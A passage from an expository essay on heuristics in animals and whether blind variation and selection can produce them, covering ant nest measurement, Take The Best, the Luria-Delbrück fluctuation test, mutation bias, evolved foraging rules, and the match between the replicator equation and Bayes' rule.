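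The wasp example shows why it is useful to identify the rule as well as what the behaviour achieves, since two rules could both save material and still produce different nests. However, the evidence for the wasps' rule is that a model matches a set of nest shapes. A stronger test would be to make a new wall seem old to the wasps, as Mallon and Franks made a small nest seem large.

Researchers have done more tests of rules for catching moving things, mostly on people. When a ball is already high in the air and coming down towards a player, the player could work out where it will land and run there, or could watch the ball and adjust their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. If the ball is 20 metres above the player's eyes and 10 metres away along the ground, keeping the angle constant requires the player to be 5 metres away when it has dropped to 10 metres, and 1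 metre away when it has dropped to 2. The distance reaches zero when the height does. The player doesn't need to know the ball's speed, the wind or the landing point to follow this rule. If the ball is still rising, the player can instead run so that its image rises at a steady rate.

A player who had calculated the landing point would run straight to it at full speed and wait. Gigerenzer reports that in experiments, skilled players catch the ball while still running, sometimes run in a slight arc, and are poor at saying where the ball will land. All of this fits the gaze rule. Players who use the rule miss some balls they could have reached by sprinting to the right spot, so it is not the best possible method.

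Hutchinson and Gigerenzer cite evidence that bats, birds, fish and insects also hold an optical angle constant when they pursue something. Gigerenzer describes studies that used cameras mounted on hawks' heads. When chasing moving prey, the hawks flew towards a point where they and the prey would meet, and turned when the prey turned to keep the angle between them constant. They flew directly at the target only when it was stationary, since flying straight at moving prey would have left them trailing behind. Bats do the equivalent with echoes.

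The many species that use this rule may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or different lineages may have developed it separately. Gigerenzer leaves the question open. Separate origins are at least plausible, because the geometry is the same for any pursuer, and animals as different as bats and insects follow the rule using different senses and bodies.

### Rules in the wrong environment

If an animal follows a heuristic, we should be able to fool it in a predictable way. Wimsatt's example is the caterpillar of the goldtail moth, which moves towards light. In spring this usually takes it to the top of a plant, where it finds the new leaves it eats. In a T-shaped maze with a light at one end and leaves at the other, the same rule would lead it away from its food. Wimsatt cites no experiment for this, so the example is better treated as an illustration of the method than as a finding.

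Errors can also reveal a rule that nobody had suspected. When an ant returns from searching for food, the direction it takes differs systematically from the straight line back to the nest. These errors gave Müller and Wehner much more evidence of the ants' method than exact homing would have. They proposed that an ant keeps an average of the directions in which it has walked, giving more weight to longer stretches.

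Some choices look foolish only because of the setting in which researchers observe them. In laboratory tests of "self-control", animals tend to prefer a small meal soon to a larger one later, even when waiting would bring them more food in the long run. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe an explanation by Stephens and Anderson, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a bird can have 2 seeds after 5 seconds or 4 seeds after 15 seconds, and then has to wait 30 seconds before it can choose again. A bird that compares seeds per second of delay will take the small meal, because 2/5 is more than 4/15. But when the 30-second wait is included, the small meal brings 2 seeds every 35 seconds and the large one 4 every 45, so the bird would get more food by choosing the large meal.

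Now suppose the bird is feeding in bushes that are 30 seconds apart. In each bush it finds 2 seeds after 5 seconds and could find 2 more by staying another 10. The total amounts and times are the same as in the laboratory. But if the bird leaves, its next 2 seeds are 35 seconds away, and if it stays they are only 10 seconds away. A bird that seeks the best immediate rate therefore stays, which is also better in the long run. A short-sighted rule can work well in the bushes because leaving delays the next meal, whereas in the laboratory the wait comes after either choice.

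In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues collect many cases of this kind. In most of them, current conditions help predict later ones in nature but not in the experiment. For example, birds, insects and fish prefer a food source that they learned about when hungry to one that they learned about when well fed, even if the second is just as good or better. In computer simulations, this preference, which looks like a mistake, can evolve where good and bad times alternate slowly and an animal cannot tell directly which it is in. Hunger is then a sign of bad times, when choosing well matters most, so it makes sense to give extra weight to food that helped then.

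A similar bias may exist in monkeys. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a recent laboratory study, examines the tendency to value a mixed offer of food only by its best item. A monkey with this bias would value a grape and a piece of carrot no more than a grape alone. The study interprets such choices as possible adaptations, but it found large differences between individuals. It leaves open whether wild capuchins show the bias and whether the bias affects their fitness.

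With enough ingenuity, one can invent a past environment in which almost any mistake would have been useful, so a model that explains one bias in one species does not by itself show that the bias is an adaptation. Fawcett and colleagues therefore ask that models predict which animals should show a bias most strongly. They expect some of these biases to be stronger in species that live on short-lived, clumped food, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazing animals, whose food is more stable. The evidence is mixed. For example, honeybees, starlings and various mammals react to a reward differently if they have recently had better or worse ones, but goldfish, toads and pigeons do not seem to. Ecology may explain this, but so may differences in the nervous systems that these animals inherited.

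### When a simple rule beats a complex one

An animal might use a simple rule only because its brain can't manage a better one. But a simple rule can also be more accurate than a complex one, as Katsikopoulos and colleagues found when training examples were scarce. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer explain why, using the same one-clue heuristic, which they call Take The Best. To guess which of two German cities is larger, one might ask whether each has a university or a team in the top football league. Take The Best has three steps:

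1. Look at the most reliable clue.
2. If the clue favours one option, choose that option and ignore all the other clues. Otherwise, look at the next most reliable clue.
3. If no clues are left, guess.

A clue's reliability is the share it gets right of the cases where it distinguishes the options. If the football clue distinguishes the two cities in 40 pairs and points to the larger one in 32 of them, its reliability is 0.8.

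Researchers compared Take The Best with more complicated methods on 83 German cities and nine clues, averaging the results over 1,000 random training sets. These methods included multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight and adds up the weighted clues, and programs that build a branching series of questions. Take The Best nearly always did better than these programs when the sample was small, and it was about as accurate as regression or better.

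Part of the explanation is that the most important clue can outweigh all the others combined. Suppose the best weights for three clues are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. If the most important clue favours Hamburg and the other two favour Bremen, Hamburg still wins by 1 to 3/4. The minor clues can never outweigh the major one, so a rule that ignores them loses nothing. If all three weights were equal, ignoring two clues would throw away useful information, and it would be better to count the clues in favour of each city, which is another simple rule. Many of the 20 data sets on which researchers tested Take The Best resembled the first case, because most clues added little information beyond what the best ones provided.

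The other part is the small sample. A method that estimates many weights from a few cities will fit accidents of those cities along with real patterns, and the accidents will cause errors when it is applied to other cities. This is called overfitting, and some mathematicians and biologists think that evolution may be subject to it. Take The Best needs to estimate only the order of the clues, and it still works well if that order is roughly right.

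Gigerenzer's research group calls a heuristic ecologically rational if it performs well in a particular environment by a particular measure, such as accuracy or speed. Take The Best is ecologically rational when a few clues dominate and less so when many matter equally. Calling a heuristic ecologically rational is a weaker claim than calling it an adaptation, which would mean that selection shaped it for that environment. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer warn against inferring the second claim from the first, because a good match between a trait and some part of the world may have nothing to do with why the trait evolved. Their example is an old suggestion that flamingos are pink as camouflage against the sunset.

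It is uncertain how much of this applies to animals. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer admit that their group mostly tested simple heuristics, so more complicated ones might have done just as well. Many animals also specialise in a few tasks in fairly stable surroundings, where protection from overfitting may matter less. Which heuristics count as simple may also depend on the species. People find it much easier to count clues than to weigh them, but selection could make an insect's sense organs more sensitive to important clues, so that the insect would only have to add up the signals to get a properly weighted answer.

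Better evidence that animals' rules fit their environments would come from cases where theory predicts different rules in different places. One example is how long an animal should search a patch for food before moving on. If all patches start out with about the same amount, each item found means that less remains, so success should make the animal more likely to leave. If some patches are rich and others nearly empty, success suggests that this patch is rich, so it should make the animal more likely to stay. Parasitic wasps search patches for caterpillars or other hosts to lay their eggs in. In some species, finding a host makes the wasp more likely to leave, and in others more likely to stay. But biologists did not know enough about how most of these species' hosts were distributed to tell whether each wasp species had the right rule.

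### The ant's rule and the six properties

A scout could follow the ant's rule without error and still misjudge a nest, because the number of crossings depends partly on chance. If crossings were independent random events, a count that averages 350 would typically vary by about 19, or 5%. That is accurate enough to reject a nest half or five-eighths the right size, but not to detect a very small difference.

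A scout can also apply the rule in a few minutes, in complete darkness, and without measuring walls or angles. The shape of the nest makes little difference as long as the scout's paths do not bunch up in one part.

The acetate experiment showed that the rule can err systematically. Anything that removes part of the trail before the second visit will make a nest seem larger than it is, so scouts will accept nests that are too small. A scout whose two paths both kept to one corner would cross its first trail too often and underestimate the area.

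The rule involves substitution because the scout responds to crossings instead of area. Area is itself a stand-in for the room the colony needs for its ants and brood. Floor area is a good guide to how many ants will fit in the flat cracks where this species lives, but it would be a poor guide in a tall cavity, so the rule is also relative to a purpose.

Descent is harder to establish. Mallon and Franks note that closely related ants lay individual scent trails outside the nest to find their way. Perhaps the ancestors of *L. albipennis* did this first and later began to use the trails for measuring. That would be a good example of an existing behaviour gaining a new use, but nobody has shown that it happened in that order. Mallon and Franks also suggest that honeybee scouts, which measure the cavities they visit, might use a related rule. There is therefore good evidence that the ant's rule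 has five of the six properties, but its descent from an earlier behaviour is only a plausible guess.

### What the behaviour does not reveal

Even a well-supported rule may not be the one the animal uses, because different rules can lead to the same choices. For instance, Take The Best and regression always agree when the clue weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. To tell them apart, one would have to observe which clues someone looks at. The same problem arose in a study of bail decisions in London. A short series of yes-or-no questions predicted about 88% of magistrates' decisions in new cases, although the magistrates said they considered much more. However, another simple rule that used all the information was also highly accurate, so the decisions alone could not show how much information the magistrates used.

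In a similar disagreement, researchers agree that colonies of house-hunting ants choose nests well but dispute how they do it. Elva Robinson and colleagues fitted ants of the same species, now called *Temnothorax albipennis*, with tiny radio tags and concluded that a colony can choose the better of two nests without its members comparing them (University of Bristol, 2009). But Milius reported in Science News that Stephen Pratt, who had earlier studied the same species using somewhat different tests, was not convinced that individual ants never make comparisons.

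Ants may also consider more than area when choosing a nest. A recent study, *Slit in a Nest Site Influences the Nest Site Selection*, found that a slit in a nest affects whether colonies of cavity-nesting ants choose it. This does not conflict with the trail rule, which only describes how ants measure area.

Simple rules may be especially common in accounts of insects because we know so little about insects. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that a researcher who had discovered some of the best examples suspected this. Ants and wasps are small and hard to observe, so a simple rule may fit all the available data until someone collects more. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer themselves favour another explanation, that people who study social insects have got into the habit of thinking in terms of rules of thumb. Neither explanation gives us reason to think that simple rules are more common in ants than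 in other animals.

Selection may not have shaped every behaviour that looks useful. *Random walks with spatial and temporal resets*, a recent study of searching ants, found that the number of scouts falls off exponentially with distance from the nest. This could be useful, because it keeps many ants close enough to raise the alarm. But the study also found that any way of moving produces the same pattern if the ants have some rule for returning home. So the pattern may be a side effect of living in a nest, even if selection has adjusted details such as how far each species ranges.

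It is also unclear how much nest size affects reproduction. *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies*, another recent study, found that larger colonies of a related ant produced more offspring capable of reproducing, but found no such effect of nest cavity volume. This is one measure of success in a different species, and a cramped nest might harm a colony in other ways, such as by limiting its growth. Still, the claim that selection favoured accurate measurement requires evidence that colonies that measure nests more accurately leave more descendants, which choice experiments do not provide.

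Computer models can help with part of this problem. In *Buffon's Needle*, Marshall describes one that compares the ants' method with a hypothetical one-visit method. Such a model can show whether the second visit is worth the time under stated assumptions, but not that ancestral ants ever tried the alternative.

Finally, an animal might learn its rule instead of inheriting it. The order of clues in Take The Best could come from natural selection, from trial and error or, in people, from instruction, and the resulting choices would look the same. Mallon and Franks studied colonies from the wild, so their scouts might have moved nests before. If ants raised without ever moving rejected small nests on their first attempt, they could not have learned the rule from previous moves, although this would not show how the rule evolved. Breeding experiments, such as those on fruit flies, can provide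 more direct evidence by showing that selection changes how animals behave over generations.

Some parts of a rule may be inherited and others learned. Babies begin to follow moving objects with their eyes at around two months, long before anyone teaches them to catch. Baseball players learn to catch through practice, but that practice relies on this early ability to keep a moving object in view. The ants might likewise inherit the ability to recognise their own trail but learn from experience how many crossings are too many.

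## Experiments that observe variation and selection directly

Variation and selection are easier to observe in bacteria than in ants, because studies of living ants can't recover the variants that selection discarded as the ants' measuring rule evolved. *E. coli* divides about every 19 minutes in nutrient broth, so a researcher can start a culture with a few hundred cells and have hundreds of millions the next day. Biologists have used such cultures to test whether variation is blind. Breeding experiments on flies and simulations of foraging animals bear on the other half of Campbell's account, that selection on blind variants is enough to produce a heuristic.

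### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, nearly all the bacteria die and the cloudy liquid clears. It often turns cloudy again within hours or days, because a few bacteria survived and their descendants are resistant. Some biologists thought that contact with the virus made the survivors resistant. Others thought that the survivors had mutated earlier and the virus killed everything else. Testing the survivors' descendants could not show which hypothesis was right, because both predict resistance.

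Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, used the variation in their counts of resistant bacteria to test the two hypotheses, which predict different amounts of variation. The counts varied greatly from day to day, and this had looked like a fault in the experiments until they realised that the predictions differed.

If exposure to the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving. The number of survivors in each culture then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events, and its variance (a measure of how widely the counts spread) equals its average. If resistance comes from mutations during growth, the number of survivors depends on when each mutation happens. In a culture that grows from one cell by doubling ten times, a mutant that appears at the first doubling leaves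 512 resistant cells, and one that appears at the eighth leaves 4. Most cultures will have few or no resistant cells, and an occasional one will have a "jackpot", a very large number of them.

A short calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose each new cell has a chance μ of mutating to resistance, and the culture ends with N cells. There were N/2ᵏ cells k generations before the end, so about μN/2ᵏ mutants arose then, and each has 2ᵏ descendants by the end. The two factors cancel, so each generation contributes μN resistant cells on average. But variance depends on the square of family size, so the same generation contributes 2ᵏ × μN to the variance. Over g generations the average is g × μN, the variance is (2ᵍ − 1) × μN, and their ratio is (2ᵍ − 1)/g. For ten generations that is about 100, where the other hypothesis predicts 1. In practice the ratio is lower, because very early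 mutations are too rare to turn up in a limited number of cultures. Luria and Delbrück corrected for this.

They first checked that their counting method was reliable. Ten samples from a single culture averaged 51.4 resistant colonies, with a variance of 27. They then grew 87 separate cultures, which averaged 28.6 resistant bacteria with a variance of 6,431. Twenty-nine had no resistant bacteria, and four had more than 200. Under a Poisson distribution with an average of 28.6, the chance that a culture has none is less than one in a trillion.

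The share of cultures with no resistant bacteria also gave an estimate of the mutation rate. If cultures undergo m mutations to resistance on average, a share e⁻ᵐ of them should undergo none. Twenty-nine of the 87 cultures, or a third, had no resistant bacteria, so m was about 1.1. This corresponds to roughly three mutations to resistance per billion cell divisions.

In the 1950s, Joshua and Esther Lederberg added evidence that does not depend on statistics. They copied the pattern of bacteria on one plate onto another, exposed only the copy to an antibiotic, and used the survivors' positions to find their siblings on the original plate. This let them breed a pure culture of resistant bacteria whose ancestors had never been exposed to the antibiotic.

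These experiments show that some useful mutations arise before they are useful, but not that all do. In *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the 1943 data with a third hypothesis, in which some mutations arise beforehand and others in response to the virus. The data clearly rule out every mutation being a response. But the mixed hypothesis fits them about as well as purely spontaneous mutation does, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameter. The data therefore can't settle whether some mutations were responses, and the similar fit isn't evidence that any were.

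Some bacteria do acquire heritable resistance from contact with a virus. Those with a CRISPR system can copy a short piece of an invading virus's DNA into their own genome, use it to recognise the virus later, and pass it on when they divide. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that Luria and Delbrück's strain happened to lack a working CRISPR system, though about half of bacteria have one. With a strain that had one, their results might have been much harder to interpret.

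CRISPR comes closer to directed mutation than any case Merlin discusses, because the inserted sequence that protects against an invader comes from that invader. The insertion is heritable and isn't blind, so in the terms used here it is guided variation, even if an insertion made by specialised machinery doesn't count as a mutation. It helps only against the kinds of invaders the machinery can handle, and the machinery itself had to evolve.

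### Mutations that seemed to arrive when needed

The fluctuation test could not detect any bacteria that responded to the virus with the right mutation. The virus kills sensitive bacteria quickly, and resistance takes effect only several generations after the mutation that causes it, so these bacteria would die before becoming resistant. To give bacteria time to respond, Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), in *The origin of mutants*, starved them instead. They spread *E. coli* with a defective gene for digesting lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The bacteria could survive there but could not multiply unless a mutation repaired the gene.

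About 20 colonies appeared on each plate within two days, and about 8 more appeared every day after that. When the researchers added the lactose one or three days late, the new colonies were late by the same amount, so the bacteria were not accumulating repairs while they starved without lactose. The researchers also checked whether mutations of all kinds were accumulating on the lactose plates. They found no increase in resistance to the amino acid valine, a trait that would have been no use to the bacteria.

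Other cases seemed even harder to explain by chance. *E. coli* that has lost its usual lactose gene can activate a spare one, but this takes at least two mutations. Each occurs less than once in 100 million cases during normal growth, and neither helps alone. Yet colonies left on lactose produced bacteria with both mutations in about two weeks.

Cairns and colleagues suggested that bacteria had "some way of producing (or selectively retaining) only the most appropriate mutations". One mechanism they proposed would work by selective retention. A starving cell would make many varied RNA copies of a gene, test the resulting proteins, and copy the most successful version back into its DNA. Such a mechanism would have overturned the standard view of mutation, but it would still have been trial and error. In Campbell's terms, the test of the proteins would be a vicarious selector.

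Later experiments made such a mechanism unnecessary. Much of this work used a strain whose lactose gene was intact except for a mutation that shifted how the cell reads it. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* (Frenoy and Bonhoeffer, 2018) describes the two explanations that emerged, one of which is that starvation raises the mutation rate throughout the genome. The synopsis *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) reports that starving cells acquire many useless mutations alongside the useful ones.

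The other explanation relies on the fact that the defective gene still works very slightly. Some cells happen to have an extra copy of it before they reach the plate, which lets them grow slowly on lactose. As they multiply, those with more copies grow faster, and each copy is another place where the repair can happen. This would also explain why the valine test found nothing, since the extra copies are of the lactose gene, not the genes involved in valine resistance.

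*Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* applied Luria and Delbrück's test to a similar case in another bacterium. The number of mutants varied widely between cultures, as expected if the first duplications happened during normal growth. Biologists still disagree about how much each explanation contributes to the lactose results. Under both explanations, however, a mutation's usefulness plays no part in causing it, so variation in these experiments was blind.

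### Mutation rates in important genes

*Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Monroe, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of new mutations across the genome of thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study. Mutations were half as common inside genes as in the surrounding DNA, and two-thirds less common in essential genes, which the plant cannot live without. Chemical marks on the DNA and other physical features accounted for most of the pattern. The paper concludes that this bias spares the plant many harmful mutations, and that it challenges the view of mutation as directionless.

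Even if the finding is right, a mechanism that protects essential genes would prevent helpful mutations in them along with harmful ones. It would not make mutations for drought tolerance more common in a drought, so the finding would not mean that mutation is directed toward what a plant needs. The protection would be useful in nearly all conditions, because a random change to an essential gene is nearly always harmful. If selection had produced it, the mutations that still occurred would be less harmful on average than they would be without it, which would be a modest form of guided variation.

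The finding is doubtful. According to the review *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, critics showed that many of the recorded mutations were errors in reading the DNA, concentrated in the regions that seemed most mutable. The original authors maintain that their result still holds. Other researchers repeated the analysis using only the most reliable mutations and saw no effect, but they had so few mutations left that they could easily have missed a real effect.

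Monroe and colleagues had also used evidence from wild plants, where harmful variants in genes tend to be rare. *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Charlesworth and Jensen, 2022) showed that selection could explain this part of the evidence. Selection removes harmful variants from genes before they can spread, so variation inside genes will differ from variation elsewhere even if the mutation rate is the same.

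To avoid that problem, researchers can breed organisms in conditions where selection has little chance to act and then count the mutations. Radrizzani and Hurst (2026), in *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*, combined such data for *E. coli*, including more than 2,500 mutations inside genes, and did a similar analysis for yeast. They controlled for several other influences, such as how often each three-letter stretch of DNA mutates. Neither essential genes nor genes for abundant proteins had lower mutation rates in either species. In *E. coli*, the genes that cells copy into RNA most often may mutate slightly less, but yeast showed no such pattern.

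They also tested the idea that bacteria keep genes that benefit from rapid change on the DNA strand where copying errors are supposedly more common, and found no difference between the strands. None of these results test thale cress directly, but they make it unlikely that selection generally protects important genes from mutation.

Mutation bias can affect the supply of beneficial mutations even when it is unrelated to what the organism needs. The most common single-letter mutations in *E. coli* are transitions, which swap a DNA letter for the chemically similar one. They make up about 54% of such mutations, compared with the third expected if all swaps were equally likely. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, engineered strains with biases ranging from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, the other kind of swap. Strains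 that mostly made the changes rare in ordinary *E. coli* had access to more beneficial mutations, according to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*. Strains that exaggerated the usual bias had up to ten times fewer.

The likely reason is that *E. coli* has been sampling transitions for a very long time and has already kept most of the beneficial ones. A biased search therefore has fewer improvements left to find among the types of mutation it tries most often. Changing the bias helps because it shifts the search toward mutations that have been tried less, and it requires no information about which of them are beneficial.

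### Lenat's plausible mutation

Douglas Lenat, who built EURISKO, a program for finding heuristics, went further than any of these researchers by conjecturing that evolution had produced rules that favour useful mutations. In October 1978, he wrote to Joshua Lederberg that comparing DNA to a computer program had led him to "an intriguing idea", and asked whether he should wait until biologists had more data (Lenat, 1978). His manuscript *The Plausible Mutation of DNA* is dated less than two weeks later.

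Lenat reasoned from automatic programming, the attempt to make computers write programs. Random changes to a program nearly always break it, and researchers made more progress when they gave the computer rules about which changes were likely to work. If DNA is a kind of program, random mutation should have the same problem, and a lineage that acquired rules for making plausible changes should outcompete the rest. Such a rule might make a mutation that lengthens a leg bone more likely to occur together with one that lengthens the muscles. Lenat guessed that the rules might be in introns, stretches inside genes that cells cut out of the RNA copy before using it to make a protein. Biologists had discovered introns only the year before and did not know their purpose.

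The idea is reasonable in principle because selection can favour traits that affect mutation. A gene that raises the mutation rate can spread by being inherited along with the beneficial mutations it causes. Many bacteria also have an emergency system, the SOS response, which detects damaged DNA and produces enzymes that can copy it, though with more errors than usual. The review *What is mutation?* argues that such regulation of mutation may be the norm, from bacteria to humans.

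But producing more mutations under stress is a much weaker ability than producing plausible ones, and it may not have evolved to speed up evolution. Frenoy and Bonhoeffer list two other possibilities. The extra mutations may be a side effect of copying damaged DNA when the alternative is death, or the stress may cause them directly. Both are hard to distinguish from a strategy for evolving faster.

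Frenoy and Bonhoeffer's experiments suggest that researchers have overestimated how much stress raises mutation rates in bacteria. If four out of five new cells die, a population needs five divisions to grow by one cell, and mutations can occur at each division. Methods that ignore deaths undercount the divisions and so overestimate the mutation rate. Frenoy and Bonhoeffer gave *E. coli* low doses of two antibiotics and measured both deaths and divisions. After they corrected for deaths, an apparent 14-fold rise in the mutation rate under norfloxacin fell to about 6-fold, and an apparent rise under kanamycin disappeared. Both drugs also left the bacteria with less genetic diversity than untreated populations, because fewer cells survived. Hydrogen peroxide did increase diversity, so stress can help a population evolve, but it does not do so reliably.

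The evidence therefore supports only a much weaker form of Lenat's conjecture. Genomes contain evolved systems that affect how much variation arises, and CRISPR gives some bacteria guided variation against one kind of threat. But this evidence doesn't show that introns play the role Lenat guessed, or that genomes contain general rules about which mutations are plausible. Without such rules, Stein and Lipton's parallel between "genetic heuristics" and a chemist's experience remains weak.

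The argument from automatic programming is also incomplete. Blind changes to a human-written program seldom work, but genomes may tolerate small changes better than such programs do. If so, blind mutation could succeed without rules to guide it.

### Changing what flies readily learn

Animal learning is a good place to study whether selection can build useful rules from mostly blind mutation, because animals learn some things much more easily than others. Rats that fall ill quickly learn to avoid a taste that came before the illness, but not a light or a sound that did. Biologists usually explain this "prepared learning" by the species' past, in which food caused illness and lights did not. This explanation is difficult to test without a record of that past.

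Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens created such a past in the laboratory. In *Experimental Evolution of Prepared Learning* (2014), they bred populations of fruit flies in which a colour or an odour could warn of quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. They controlled how reliable each warning was. For example, in some populations only the odour reliably signalled quinine.

After 40 generations, the experimenters tested how well the flies learned each association. Flies from populations where odour was reliable and colour was unreliable had evolved to be more sensitive to the pairing of quinine with odour and less sensitive to its pairing with colour.

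Studies of choices alone could not show whether a preference for one clue over another is inherited or learned. The flies' rule was partly inherited and partly learned. Selection changed how readily they learned from one clue compared with another, but each fly still had to learn during its own life what the clue meant.

The experiment started with flies that could already see colours, smell odours and learn about both, so it shows that selection can adjust an existing rule, but not that it can build one from nothing. Forty generations is also a short time for new mutations to arise, so selection probably worked mainly on genetic differences that the first flies already had. Those differences may have arisen blindly, but the experiment did not observe their origin.

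### Foragers that evolved a way to search

In a computer simulation, researchers can start with much less, and they know the variation is blind because they write the mutation procedure themselves. Campeau, Simons and Stevens (2024), in *Intermittent Search, Not Strict Lévy Flight, Evolves under Relaxed Foraging Distribution Constraints*, used an evolutionary algorithm to study how an animal should search for food when it has no idea where it is.

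Many biologists believe that evolution has led animals to use a Lévy walk in this situation. A Lévy walk mixes many short moves with a few long ones. In the standard version, a move of length 10 is a hundred times rarer than a move of length 1. Many animals seem to move this way, and Lévy walks did well in earlier simulations. But the patterns that could evolve in those simulations all came from the same mathematical family, so the limited options may partly explain the result.

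Campeau and colleagues removed this restriction. Each of their foragers inherited a list of 200 move lengths, each a whole number from 1 to 498. The forager lived on a grid of 997 by 997 squares containing 994 items of food, and if it left the grid, it entered another like the first. It repeatedly picked a length from its list at random and moved in a random direction until it had covered that distance or come across food. It could sense only the square it was on and had no memory.

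The foragers that found more food, averaged over a lifetime of about 20 million steps, then left more offspring. Each offspring received half of its list from each of two parents, and the program then changed 12 of the 200 lengths by small random amounts. Some populations of 100 foragers started from random lists, and others from lists in which every length was 1.

All 13 simulations ended with similar patterns, whether the food was clumped or spread out. Almost all the lengths on the list were very short, and on average two or three of the 200 were close to the maximum of 498, with practically nothing in between. This is called intermittent search, and it resembles how people look for mushrooms, searching one spot thoroughly before walking to another. The few long moves would cover roughly two-thirds of the total distance if no food interrupted them. Populations that started from random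 lists took about 400 generations to reach the pattern, and those that started with only the shortest moves took about 5,000.

The researchers then made the evolved foragers compete for a limited number of places, in 288 contests against Lévy walkers and 36 against the foragers' own ancestors. The evolved foragers won every contest, usually within two generations. This is strong evidence that blind variation and selection can find a good rule that nobody wrote into the program. The researchers had not expected a particular answer, and had listed Lévy walks, patterns that matched the food, and something new as possible outcomes.

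The evolved pattern has several properties of a heuristic. It takes very little effort to follow and usually finds food, but doesn't guarantee it. It also has a predictable weakness, because a forager may make a long move while there is still plenty of food nearby. It lacks Wimsatt's property of substitution, since the forager does not respond to any sign that stands in for food. Many real animals do use such a sign when they search more intensively where they have just found something. This simulation made the fewest assumptions and produced the simplest rule. Other simulations have evolved or learned the more intensive search, but Campeau and colleagues note that they either built in the option of switching between two kinds of search or gave the foragers the ability to learn.

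The foragers often stopped partway through a long move because they found food, which added intermediate lengths to their short and long moves. When the researchers analysed only the distances the foragers actually moved, as someone watching real animals would have to, the pattern usually looked like a Lévy walk. An observer in the field would probably have inferred the wrong rule. In the simulation, the researchers could compare the behaviour with the inherited list that produced it, but nobody can yet do this for an ant.

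Breeding experiments also spare researchers from guessing what past environment would explain an animal's behaviour. Dunlap and Stephens compared populations of flies whose different histories they had chosen themselves.

The drawback of this control is that researchers decide what counts as success. The evolved foragers' long moves clustered around 498 because that was the longest move the program allowed. Campeau and colleagues found that the pattern still beat Lévy walks when they doubled or halved the size of the grid, but they had adjusted the long moves to fit the new size themselves. They suspect that a real animal could keep walking until it found food instead of moving a fixed distance. They also warn that intermittent search may have too many disadvantages for some real animals to evolve it, or that they may be unable to evolve it at all.

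Both experiments also left out much of what animals deal with. The simulated foragers had no predators or mates, and the reliability of the flies' warnings stayed at the level the researchers set. Selection in the wild works on many problems at once and over far longer periods, and a rule that solves one problem may make another worse.

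## Mathematical results on natural selection as a learning rule

Mathematics can help determine which rules selection can produce at all, because a theorem applies to every case that meets its assumptions. Experiments with flies and simulated foragers show what selection did in particular cases. Many of the relevant theorems come from machine learning research, because the equation for a population under selection is identical to an equation for learning from evidence. However, this match covers less of evolution than it first seems to.

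### Selection and Bayes' rule

The earlier formula for how a rule spreads comes from counting offspring. N animals with an average fitness of W leave N × W offspring, and the share p of them that follow a rule with fitness w leave N × p × w. Dividing the second number by the first gives the rule's share of the next generation:

p′ = p × w / W.

Biologists call this the replicator equation. With three rules, it works as follows:

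| Rule | Share | Fitness | Share × fitness | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.397 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.317 |

The average fitness is the sum of the fourth column, 1.26. Rule B's share of the population shrinks even though it is fitter than rule A, because its fitness is below the average. If the fitnesses stay the same, rule C makes up about 99% of the population after ten generations.

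Now suppose a doctor thinks that a patient's fever has one of three causes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A blood test comes back positive, as it does for 40% of patients with the first cause, 48% with the second and 80% with the third. To revise the probabilities, the doctor uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence. She multiplies each probability by the chance of a positive test given that cause, then divides by the overall chance of a positive test, which is 0.504. The new probabilities are 0.397, 0.286 and 0.317, exactly the same as the new shares of the three rules, because 40, 48 and 80 are in the same proportions as 1, 1.2 and 2.

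*Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) uses this match to apply results from learning theory to biology. Each variant corresponds to a hypothesis, its share of the population to the hypothesis's probability, and its fitness to the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. One can measure how much a population "learns" in a generation by multiplying each variant's new share by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old share, then adding up the results. For the three rules, this gives about 0.059 bits, compared with one bit for learning the result of a fair coin toss.

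Over many generations a variant's fitnesses multiply, just as the likelihoods of independent pieces of evidence do, so the variant with the highest average logarithm of fitness wins in the long run. This is why a lineage with two offspring every year outgrows one that alternates between one and three.

The population learns only which variant leaves the most descendants. A doctor's hypothesis about the cause of a fever can be true or false, but an animal that hides at every rustle doesn't represent any hypothesis about predators. Its rule can spread even though most rustles are harmless.

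The larger omission is variation, because the replicator equation describes only the selective retention of existing rules. A rule that no animal follows stays at zero however useful it would be, just as a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If rule C had not already existed, the equation would have predicted that rule B would take over. The equation also leaves out chance, which matters in small populations.

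### How fast a population learns

If a population resembles a Bayesian learner, one can ask how well it learns. In *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023) compared a simulated population with a learner they had built for the same task. Both had to find out which of two variants, A or B, was twice as fit as the other.

The population followed the Moran process, a standard model that includes chance. At each step, one individual reproduces, with fitter individuals more likely to be chosen, and its offspring replaces another individual picked at random. The simulation started with 500 of each variant, and the share of A represented the population's confidence that A was fitter.

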